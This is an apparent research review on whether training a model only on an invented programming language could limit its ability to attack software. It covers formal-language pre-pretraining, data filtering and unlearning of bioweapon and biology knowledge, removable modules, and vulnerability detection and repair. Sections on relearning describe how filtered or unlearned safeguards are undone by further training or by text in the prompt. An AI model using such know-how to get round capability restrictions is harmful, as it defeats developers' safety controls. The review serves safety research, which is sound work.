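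The experiment would work better with a stronger model than talkie. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, no larger vintage model appears to have come out. Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM, which has an earlier cutoff of 1913 and more careful filtering, but only 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of text. It did worse than talkie on all three standard tests. For now, the experiment would have to use a model about as capable as GPT-2 XL, which may be too weak to become a good programmer in any language.

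## Training on artificial formal languages first

Several teams have trained models on strings of brackets, sorted lists or simulated grids before giving them any ordinary text or code. These experiments test transfer in the direction that matters for the imagined model, from an invented formalism to English and mainstream code. The early training often gives a model a head start, which is usually modest and depends on the training set-up. But every model had also trained on real Python or Java before being tested on programming.

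### Brackets before English

In pre-pretraining, researchers briefly train a new model on strings from a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and then train it on real data in the usual way. They compare it with an otherwise identical model trained only on the real data. If the first model reaches the same loss with less real data, the early training helped it learn more efficiently.

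The best-known examples are Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets:

```
( [ ] { ( ) } )
```

Suppose a formal language consists of nested brackets, and a sequence has opened `(` and then `{` without closing either. The next symbol could open another bracket, but if it closes one, it must be `}`. To predict this, a model has to track which brackets are open and in what order, however many symbols come in between. Predicting the closing brackets in a line of Python like `total = add(xs[0], double(xs[1]))` takes the same skill. Other formal languages might teach copying, which is useful in code because programs reuse the same names.

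Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four formal languages.

| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| One type of bracket, nested | `((()))` |
| Many types, nested | `([{}])` |
| Many types, pairs may cross | `([{])}` |
| A string followed by its copy | `123123` |

After each first stage, models with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets lowered the final loss most, followed by nested brackets of many types. Both worked better than a first stage of extra web text. The copying language did not lower the loss, and random strings raised it.

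The researchers then trained a model with a billion parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Training it first on crossing brackets let it reach the same loss as training on text alone, but with 33% fewer tokens across both stages. They illustrate how to calculate such a saving with a hypothetical example in which 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text give the same loss as 10,000 steps on text alone. Each bracket step replaces eight text steps, and the total saving is 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35%.

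Training on crossing brackets helped most when it lasted only 500 steps, and too much formal training did harm. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the saving per step by the much larger amount of invented code that the imagined model would train on.

Hu and colleagues expected the best languages to train on first to have both nested structure and rules that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Their results only partly fit this. Nested brackets of many types gave a lower loss than nested brackets of one type, even though the many-type language meets only the first condition and the one-type language meets both.

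They also found that the model reused what it had learned. Some of its attention heads (the units that look up earlier tokens) became important for predicting brackets, and after the second stage the same heads were important for English grammar. The experiments included no code.

### Sorting, stacks and cellular automata

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) did test code, and used a wider range of formal data. Its models learned to sort lists, reverse them, remove duplicates and combine two lists without repeats. Another task was to work out a stack's contents after a series of operations. For example, after "push 4, push 7, pop, push 2", the stack holds 2 on top of 4.

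Training on formal languages first had large effects on very small models. In one test, the model had to find the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Training on brackets first raised its accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols in the formal data eliminated the gains, so the order of the symbols mattered, not just their frequency.

A useful skill could also be hard to detect. A model that had first learned to remove duplicates scored 19% on the lookup test, but it scored 89% when the researchers kept only its attention layers and reset everything else before the second stage. The attention layers contained something useful, but the other layers interfered. A restricted model's poor first results in Python might similarly understate what it could reuse.

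Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on CodeParrot, a collection of Python files from GitHub. After a first stage of 2.1 million tokens, a model reached the same loss with only 67% of the roughly one billion tokens of Python it would otherwise have needed. By that measure, the first stage replaced about 330 million tokens of Python, over 150 times its own length.

The transfer did not depend on shared vocabulary. Between the stages, the researchers replaced the model's representations of individual tokens with random ones, so it had to learn every symbol in Python from scratch. Overlap in keywords and names was among the best predictors of transfer in the fine-tuning experiments with real languages, but some of what a model learns evidently carries over without it.

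*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of formal data, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to the same rule. Each grid was 12 by 12, and each cell held one of ten values. A small, randomly generated neural network set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence used a new network, so the language model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

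Models with 1.6 billion parameters were trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, then on 13 billion tokens of Python from CodeParrot. The table compares them with models trained on nested brackets before Python, or on Python alone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Test after training on Python | Python only | Brackets first | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|
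| Perplexity on new Python | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 6.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| HumanEval, 32 attempts | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.8% |

The automata improved prediction by about 4%, but the small gain on HumanEval was not statistically significant and disappeared with 32 attempts. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. Brackets improved prediction almost as much as the automata, which suggests that most of this benefit does not require very rich formal data.

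Simple automata helped more than complex ones with Python, but less with web text. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink the data. Data from the automata that helped most with Python shrank to 30–40% of its original size, and Python itself shrank to 32%. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the formal data to that of the target.

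### Learning from random programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why training on the outputs of random programs might be useful. Random symbols contain nothing to learn, but if a program prints its random input twice, a model that learns to copy can predict the second half of the output. Other programs produce other patterns, and feeding one program's output into another can produce richer ones. A model trained on enough of these outputs might learn general ways of finding patterns.

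Most random programs produce dull output, so *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains one model to write programs and another to predict their output. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. The model that writes programs gets a higher reward for those that help the other model improve. Both models start with random weights and train on no human text or code.

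This is quite different from learning an invented programming language. The model that predicts the outputs never writes a program, and the programs have no purpose that anyone could describe in English. A model learning an invented programming language would instead practise turning requests into working code.

### Disputes over the head start

The benefit can disappear when the comparison model starts training with better initial values. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. They first got a similar result, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they made the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training smaller. This change alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the two methods became indistinguishable.

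Lee and colleagues tried two other ways of initialising the comparison model, but neither closed the gap. Jiang and colleagues found that shuffling the weights after the first stage largely removed the benefit in their small models, so the exact arrangement of the weights mattered. A better comparison model might still catch up, however. Stern and colleagues repeated the automata experiment on web text, so the Python result could still hold.

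They also compared training partly on formal data with training only on web text, using the same total computation. Including formal data never gave better results, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the model had to train on them repeatedly. The same was true for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

A restricted model would already have been trained on the invented formalism, so the relevant question is whether that training reduces the amount of new data needed afterwards. When Stern and colleagues added formal data without reducing the computation used for text, brackets and automata helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With the best initialisation, the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. If Python follows the same pattern, earlier formal training would help most when there is little Python to train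 on.

Other attempts to repeat the bracket results have also had mixed success. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect varied with model size, how the model splits text into tokens, and the human language. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reported gains on some benchmarks in larger experiments, but did not attribute them to better grammar.

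Stern and colleagues suspect that models forget much of what the first stage teaches. In one run, the first stage used ordinary code instead of a formal language, and the model's predictions of code began to get worse as soon as it switched to web text. When the researchers made code 5% of every batch throughout training, its predictions of code kept improving, though its predictions of web text did not clearly improve. The imagined model would resemble the second case more, because it would train on English and invented code together.

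### Searching for better formal data

In the experiments with brackets and automata, researchers chose the formal data by hand. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had Claude Sonnet 4 search for better data by rewriting a Python program that generates it. Each search had ten rounds:

1. Claude writes a generator, or rewrites the best one so far.
2. A small network trains on the strings it produces.
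3. A copy of the network trains on the real data, such as Python.
4. If the copy predicts new examples at least as well as the best previous one, the search keeps the generator and the network. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version of both.

The generators produced strings of capital letters, digits, brackets and other symbols. They mixed many patterns, including nested brackets, automata, sorting, arithmetic, stacks and counters. A check rejected common English words, so the strings were not disguised Python. But Claude saw short samples of the real data, and for code it added rules with names such as `func_def` and `try_catch`, so part of the formal data could imitate Python's structure.

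To compare the generators fairly, Gu and colleagues used each one to train a new network for 60,000 steps. Every network then trained on the same 10,000 Python examples for up to 10,000 steps. The table shows perplexity on two collections of code, averaged over nine runs.

| First stage | CodeSearchNet | CodeParrot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 | 3.20 |
| Jiang and colleagues' generators | 4.77 | 3.39 |
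| Hand-written mixture | 4.50 | 3.30 |
| Claude's first generator | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Best generator from the search | 4.00 | 3.21 |

The search reduced perplexity on CodeSearchNet by more than a quarter compared with no first stage, but gave no benefit on CodeParrot. The other generators made results on CodeParrot slightly worse. Both collections contain Python, the only programming language Gu and colleagues tested, so the difference does not mean that the method works for one programming language and not another.

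(The paper also gives figures of 4.04 and 5.68 for CodeSearchNet. Those come from the networks left at the end of each search, which had trained on different amounts of formal data.)

The comparison between generators is fair, but the networks without a first stage got no other training in place of its 60,000 steps, so a pretrained network had up to seven times as many training steps in total as one trained only on Python. Results on CodeSearchNet also varied much more between runs, especially without a first stage. Perhaps small networks often learn slowly at first on that collection, and almost any structured warm-up helps.

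The benefit shrank with more training on real data. Averaged over the two code collections and two collections of English, perplexity was 1.69 points higher without the first stage after 2,000 steps, but only 0.31 points higher after 20,000. On English encyclopedia articles, the benefit after 10,000 steps also shrank as the networks got larger, though all of them were tiny, with 0.15 to 3.4 million parameters.

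Claude developed generators of formal data for four puzzles, and data from two of them worked about as well for Python as data from generators developed for Python itself. The generator for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, gave perplexities of 3.98 on CodeSearchNet and 3.15 on CodeParrot, and the one for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, gave 4.01 and 3.20. The generators for the other two puzzles transferred less well, with perplexities of 4.41 and 4.55 on CodeSearchNet. In another search, Claude never saw the Blocksworld puzzles, but its generators helped networks solve almost as many of them as when it had seen them. The data probably helped by giving networks general practice with nesting, sequences and changing state, which code in most invented programming languages would also provide.

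### Compiler code alongside source code

An older approach trains models on an unfamiliar notation alongside mainstream code instead of before it. Many compilers first translate a program into an intermediate representation, a low-level notation that people rarely write. For example, the expression `n % 2` in either C or Rust typically becomes something like this in the notation of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools:

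```
srem i32 %n, 2
```

`srem` means the remainder of signed numbers, and `i32` means a 32-bit integer. In 2024, the IRCoder project continued training existing code models on programs paired with their intermediate code, which improved the models' performance across programming languages. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes using similar pairs to help a model with low-resource languages. The model's developers took the programs from accepted solutions to programming problems, since many other files do not compile on their own.

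The models also trained on plenty of mainstream source code, and each pair contained source code next to its translation. These results therefore do not show that a model could learn to program from intermediate code and then move to Python. The intermediate code probably helped by linking languages, much as parallel programs did before reinforcement learning.

A compiler can automatically pair programs with their low-level translations, without a language model that knows both notations. If an invented language had a compiler that used LLVM, an outsider could pair its programs with the same low-level notation that C and Rust programs compile to. This shared notation might help a restricted model transfer its skill to mainstream languages.

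### From a head start to working programs

Gu and colleagues' best CodeParrot result was a perplexity of about 3.2 per character, which means the network typically gave the correct next character a probability of 31%. At that rate, it had about a 1 in 110,000 chance of producing a particular ten-character piece of code. The network could not program, though the formal training may have helped it learn.

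Some of the larger models could write simple Python. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a 124-million-parameter model whose training began with formal languages solved some MBPP problems, while the same model without that stage solved none in up to 80 attempts. Solving problems is better evidence of usable skill than a lower loss. But the prompt included three solved examples, and both models had trained on about a billion tokens of Python before the test. The models that Lee and colleagues tested had trained on 13 billion.

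None of these studies tests mainstream programming in a model trained without mainstream code. Lee and colleagues came closest, but they tested on web text instead of code. They trained a model only on automata, then matched the words in each passage to automaton symbols and measured how well the model predicted the passage. Its predictions improved a little early in training, but the benefit did not last. The matching removed the meaning of the words, so the model could use only patterns such as repetition and could not learn what a Python keyword does.

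The small benefits in these experiments are a poor estimate of how much a model could transfer from a large collection of programs in an invented language, because those programs would teach it much more than brackets or automata. The experiments show that some general skills might transfer even from formal languages that contain no programs, but a model would still have to learn most of Python from Python itself.

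## How long a gap in training data lasts

If a model has to learn most of Python from Python itself, a restriction on its training code lasts only until someone trains it on enough Python. Leaving mainstream code out of the training data is a form of data filtering, which researchers have tested mainly on scientific knowledge. Gaps made by filtering have usually lasted much longer than those made by erasing knowledge from a finished model. But most of the missing knowledge in those tests was factual, and a gap in programming skill might close faster.

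### Models that never learned about bioweapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main collection. A looser filter used a second model to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, whether or not its data was filtered.

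The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test the models on background knowledge that might help someone make a bioweapon. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore added a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

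The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps had usually undone safeguards that developers added after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

The gap lasts a long time by the field's standards, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had already trained on. The extra training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the project that produced their documents and test questions cost more than $200,000.

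Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked against both further training and text in the prompt.

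The same month, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect from removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on code and other harmless subjects did not drop significantly. The researchers did not test how quickly the models could relearn the material.

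### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. They take less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but are usually much easier to undo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes a likely reason. Safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it, so further training only has to undo the wrapper. A model that never learned the material has to learn it from the new data.

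In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much retraining models needed to recover a missing subject. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried several ways of removing biology. These included RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, and two data filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it could predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

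| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models therefore needed about two-thirds that much biology text, while the unlearned model needed about a tenth. Training on the rest of Wikipedia had evidently done little to reduce the amount the filtered models needed.

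The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, which confines a subject to parts of the model that they can later delete:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, update only the reserved parts.
3. When it trains on articles confidently labelled as something else, switch the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
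4. When it trains on unlabelled articles, update everything as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved parts to zero.

The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 5%, but it was less affected by mistakes in the labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parts of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish only as well as a model trained normally on all the English and about 1 million tokens of Spanish. An ordinary filter would have missed the unlabelled text and let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

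This could matter for code, because Python turns up in web pages and in files of other programming languages. Python is easier to recognise than dangerous biology, but there is far more of it to catch. Removing Spanish is more like removing a programming language than removing biology is, but the researchers measured relearning only for biology.

### Results from 2026

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least compared with training on unfiltered data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared two ways of filtering medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When only medical words and phrases were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents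 were removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

The gap was also harder to close after token removal. Relearning took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning with RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than Shilov and colleagues found. It is hard to say why, because the studies used different models, subjects and filters, but medical phrases left in other documents may have given the model a head start. If so, the gap left by a filter that misses many fragments may last little longer than one left by unlearning.

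Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. They warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt, which could make filtering less effective again at larger scales. Larger models already needed less relearning as a proportion of their original training, whichever method the researchers used.

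*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a restriction on code. The model had removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. For an 800-million-parameter model, the training data included about 40 million tokens of Lisp and 2.4 billion tokens of other programming languages. Deleting the Lisp module should leave a model that knows mainstream languages but has hardly learned Lisp. Any help the other languages give with Lisp is therefore transfer from mainstream languages to a less common one, while the imagined model would need transfer in the opposite direction.

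The researchers scored each model by how far through training an unfiltered model was when it predicted a subject equally well. A score of 0.5 means halfway, and lower scores on a removed subject mean better removal. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out, and one training run could replace five. Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, with average scores on removed subjects of 0.60 and 0.85 respectively when half the training data had no labels.

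Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues found that larger models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms but fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. They suggest that small models improve at any subject mostly by learning general patterns of language, which they can get from other text, while larger models also learn details that appear only in text on the subject, so they lose more when it is missing. This would make sense for programming too, since a small model might mainly learn how brackets and indentation work, while a large one might also learn how to use thousands of library functions.

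The removed knowledge also seemed harder to restore in larger models, but the test became weaker as the models grew. It always used about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly a fifth of the subject's original training text for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. The main comparisons average several subjects, so they don't show whether Lisp was easier to relearn than virology.

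These models are all much smaller than today's best systems. Anthropic says it has not used the removable modules in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Missing facts and missing skills

A model cannot easily infer a specific fact about a virus from the rest of biology. Programming is a more general skill, and a model could still learn much of it from training data restricted to certain languages. Roland and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from one they want to keep when the two overlap heavily. Skill in an invented language would overlap with skill in Python by design, since the developer would want the model to program well in the invented language.

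O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Programming involves both kinds of learning. A model can learn to break a problem into steps from almost any code, but it has to learn the order of a library function's arguments from that library's documentation or from code that uses it. The filtering results are therefore a better guide to how models learn library details than to how they learn general programming skills.

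In an experiment that may also be relevant, they tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about the missing subject, but this often raised the models' scores on biology questions. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers. An invented programming language would similarly give a model practice with the concepts behind Python. The comparison is loose, because models could score well on the biology questions by guessing, whereas a program has to run correctly.

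Text about Python is also much easier to obtain than text about bioweapons, so mainstream languages don't have the shortage of good training text that O'Brien and colleagues expect to slow people down. A restricted model could also be given free Python manuals in its prompt, much as the filtered models were given biology abstracts. But the researchers wrote the biology questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract alone, and writing a program takes more than finding the right passage in a manual. This may be why manuals alone helped only modestly with Gleam and MoonBit.

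Running a program can show within seconds that it failed, and often on which line. A model that can write a few working Python programs can therefore help produce its own training data, as the Q models did. Most facts about pathogens can't be checked this quickly, and testing a claim about a virus may take weeks in a laboratory.

The gap could still be slow to close because expert skill takes a lot of data. Suppose an unrestricted model trained on 64 billion tokens of Python, the amount Yang and colleagues used for each language. If catching up took two-thirds as much data as the original training, as it did for biology in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a restricted model would need about 43 billion tokens. That is about 140 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models. At O'Brien and colleagues' training speed, a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about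 three days to catch up on 64 processors.

The estimate is probably too high, because knowing how to program should help with Python much more than knowing history helps with biology. Hernandez and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier training on other languages would greatly reduce the amount of Python data needed, at least at first. But even 43 billion tokens would be only 8% of the original training data for O'Brien and colleagues' models. This much training might be expensive for an individual, but a company that could train such a model could easily afford it.

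The model would regain some skills faster than others. It might write short Python programs after very little training, then take far longer to learn the libraries and tools that professional work depends on. The fine-tuned talkie, for example, had only partial skill and could fix only an occasional bug. Because a single figure for the data needed to relearn coding could be misleading, it would be more useful to measure separately how much a model needs to write a sorting function, use an unfamiliar library and fix a bug in a large project.

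How long the gap lasts also depends on who has the model's weights. Anyone who has them can retrain the model, but a user of a closed model may only be able to supply text in a prompt. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could work it out again or learn it from a prompt. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could watch for prompts that supply the missing knowledge, and that reading millions of tokens would at least require extra computation. Monitoring is a more convincing answer for virology than for Python, because a long prompt full of virology might look suspicious, while a Python manual would be ordinary.

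Researchers could test this more directly by reversing the Lisp experiment. They would train one model on English and Lisp and another on English, Lisp and mainstream languages, then measure how much Python training the first needed to solve as many problems as the second. Repeating the test with a third model, trained only on English, would show how much Lisp had reduced the Python training needed. Lisp has loops, functions and English keywords, so the result would probably underestimate how long the gap would last for a model trained on a language with less in common with Python.

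## Which parts of dangerous software skill depend on a language

A model trained only on code in an invented language would start without fluency in Python or C, but it would probably have most of the other skills that harmful software work requires. Fluency is often not the main obstacle when models try to find or repair security flaws. Almost all the models tested had already trained on many mainstream languages, so the results mostly concern transfer between well-known languages and are weaker evidence about transfer from an invented language to a mainstream one.

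### The restriction

A developer who adopted the restriction would remove all mainstream code from the training data and replace it with code in an invented language. The model would still train on ordinary English. When someone needed a Python program, a trusted translator, such as a transpiler the developer controls, would convert the model's program into Python. The aim is a model that can do useful programming for its developer but is much less able to attack ordinary software.

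The closest published proposal appears to be *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024), which suggests training a scientific model only on text translated into Sumerian.

Whether the restriction would work depends on which of the skills used in an attack are specific to one programming language. The table divides attack skills into five parts.

| Part of the skill | Would an invented language remove it? |
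|---|---|
| Reasoning about algorithms | No |
| Knowledge of operating systems and network protocols | Mostly not, because English text explains much of it |
| Recognising kinds of flaw | Partly, since some flaws occur only in certain languages |
| Fluency in the target's language | Yes, until the model learns the language |
| Persistence with tools | Probably not, if the model practises with tools in its own language |

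Public tests mostly measure defensive work, which draws on much of the same knowledge as attacks.

### Algorithms and systems

Changing the notation would barely affect algorithmic reasoning, because it removes no algorithms from the code. In Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually chose the same algorithm in the invented language PyLang as in Python. A developer could leave out particular algorithms, but this restriction on content would work just as well in Python.

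Most knowledge of operating systems and protocols should transfer too. The rules for who may read a file, or for how two computers open a connection, are the same whichever language a program is written in, and manuals and standards explain them in English. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this knowledge models learn from prose and how much from code.

A mistake by a flaw-finding model shows how this knowledge differs from fluency. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether code has a security flaw. The model wrongly warned that another user could interfere with a C function that writes to a file. The researchers explain that the file was probably in a system directory that ordinary users cannot change. The model had followed the code correctly but did not consider where the program would run.

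Knowledge of particular programs is more likely to disappear. In the web server Nginx, the model missed some flaws that involved distant parts of the program. Two larger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, caught some of these even though their prompts did not include the relevant code. Nie and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned Nginx's internals in training. The restriction would remove this knowledge if it came from Nginx's source code, which is written in C, but not if it came from documentation and discussions.

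### Recognising flaws

A model that writes a language well can still miss security flaws in code written in that language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 functions in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. About half had a real security flaw, and the rest were fixed versions. Without extra training, GPT-4o classified 49.9% correctly, no better than guessing. With fine-tuning and three examples in the prompt, it classified 72% correctly, ranging from 66% in Python to 81% in Go.

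GPT-4o could already write all seven languages, so it did not initially lack fluency. It may have known too little about software flaws, or needed to see more of each program, since the researchers showed it one function at a time. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Nie and colleagues tested whether this kind of recognition carries over to another language. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed and sound code in Python, C and C++, along with two larger models' reasoned explanations of each case, then tested it on 5,809 pieces of Java code. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are correct with the share of flaws found and have a maximum of 1.

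| Training | Python | Python, new kinds of flaw | C | C, new kinds of flaw | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

The model trained on answers alone did better overall in Python and C, but much worse in Java and on kinds of flaw missing from its training. This suggests that working through what a program does transfers better than matching patterns in its text. If so, changing the notation would do less to limit models that reason at length, as most leading models now do.

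The Java score is less impressive than it looks. The model scored higher in Java, which was missing from its fine-tuning data, than in the languages it was fine-tuned on, probably because the Java test was easier. All the Java code came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs whose C and C++ part supplied some of the training examples. Qwen had also presumably been trained on plenty of Java before the fine-tuning.

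Narrower detectors lose more when the language changes. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.91 when a detector was trained and tested in the same language, and 0.74 to 0.78 when it moved between Java, Python and C++. The detector converts every program's structure into a common format and combines this with features that represent the program's meaning. Across languages, meaning alone scored 0.68 to 0.71 and structure alone scored 0.52 to 0.57. These results suggest that the meaning features contribute more to the transfer than the common format does, although the paper credits the format.

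PatchRNN, an older detector trained mostly on C and C++, did worse still. According to *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), it found 77% of the flaws in C and 80% in C++ but only 33% in Java. No detector in that comparison did well in every language.

Converting programs to a shared notation can avoid much of this loss. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (2026) trained a detector on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) written in Solidity, the usual language for them, and tested it on contracts in Vyper, which has few labelled examples. The study first converted both languages into the same intermediate code. For three kinds of flaw, the detector's rates of false alarms and of missed flaws were only 10 to 12%. An outsider could do the same for an invented language, given a suitable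 compiler.

Some flaws depend on the language. C and C++ programmers manage memory by hand and often make mistakes with it, while Shu and colleagues note that Python's flaws tend to involve a program's logic or how it handles input. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that the share of bugs that are security flaws also varies by language. Among bugs that automated testing had found in open-source projects, security flaws made up 46% in Java projects, about 23% in C and C++, and much less in Python and Rust.

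The invented language's design could therefore matter more than its appearance. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, explains that models learn common flaws as well as idioms from public code. Translating that code into a language without manual memory management would carry over many of its logic errors but not its memory errors. The model's training data would then include memory errors only in English descriptions. This might make the model worse at attacking C programs in particular, but any safety gain would come from removing manual memory management, which a developer could not do just by changing keywords and punctuation.

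### Repairing flaws in several languages

Repair is a harder test because the model has to locate the flaw and write code that works. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on repairs in the same seven languages that Shu and colleagues used. It performed fairly evenly across the languages, best in Go and worst in C and C++. It also beat a specialised repair model on TypeScript, which was not in the fine-tuning data, but TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, so the skill did not have to transfer far. The main score, 28.7%, counts only repairs that match the developers' text exactly, so it misses correct repairs written another way.

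Running the repaired programs gives a better measure. Wei, Zeng and colleagues' *PATCHEVAL* (2025) counts a repair only if the flaw is gone and the program's other tests still pass. It tested ten models and three coding agents on 230 real flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, and the best result was 23%. All of them repaired fewer flaws in Python than in Go or JavaScript, although models usually have more Python to train on.

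Newer models do far better with help. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair*, tested five models on 173 of the same flaws and on 55 in C and C++. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each worked alone and then as part of a repair system, which has three stages:

1. The model investigates the flawed code with tools that trace where data comes from and which paths the program can take.
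2. The system retrieves similar flaws and their fixes from a store of past cases.
3. The model writes a repair, and the system runs the tests and reports any failures. The model can try up to five times.

The table shows the average share of flaws that the five models repaired.

| Language | Flaws | Model alone | With the repair system |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 55 | 47% | 79% |
| Go | 62 | 23% | 71% |
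| JavaScript | 47 | 26% | 77% |
| Python | 64 | 14% | 70% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rows shrinks from 33 points to 9 with the system. Python comes last in both columns, so the order does not follow how well models know each language. The C and C++ flaws come from a separate, older collection, which may be easier, and the models could have trained on the published fixes.

Individual models varied more. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 84% of the flaws in C and C++, which tied for the best result, but only 60% in the other languages. Qwen3.5-Plus repaired 75% in C and C++ and 86% in the other languages. A model's success in one group of languages therefore only roughly predicts its success in another.

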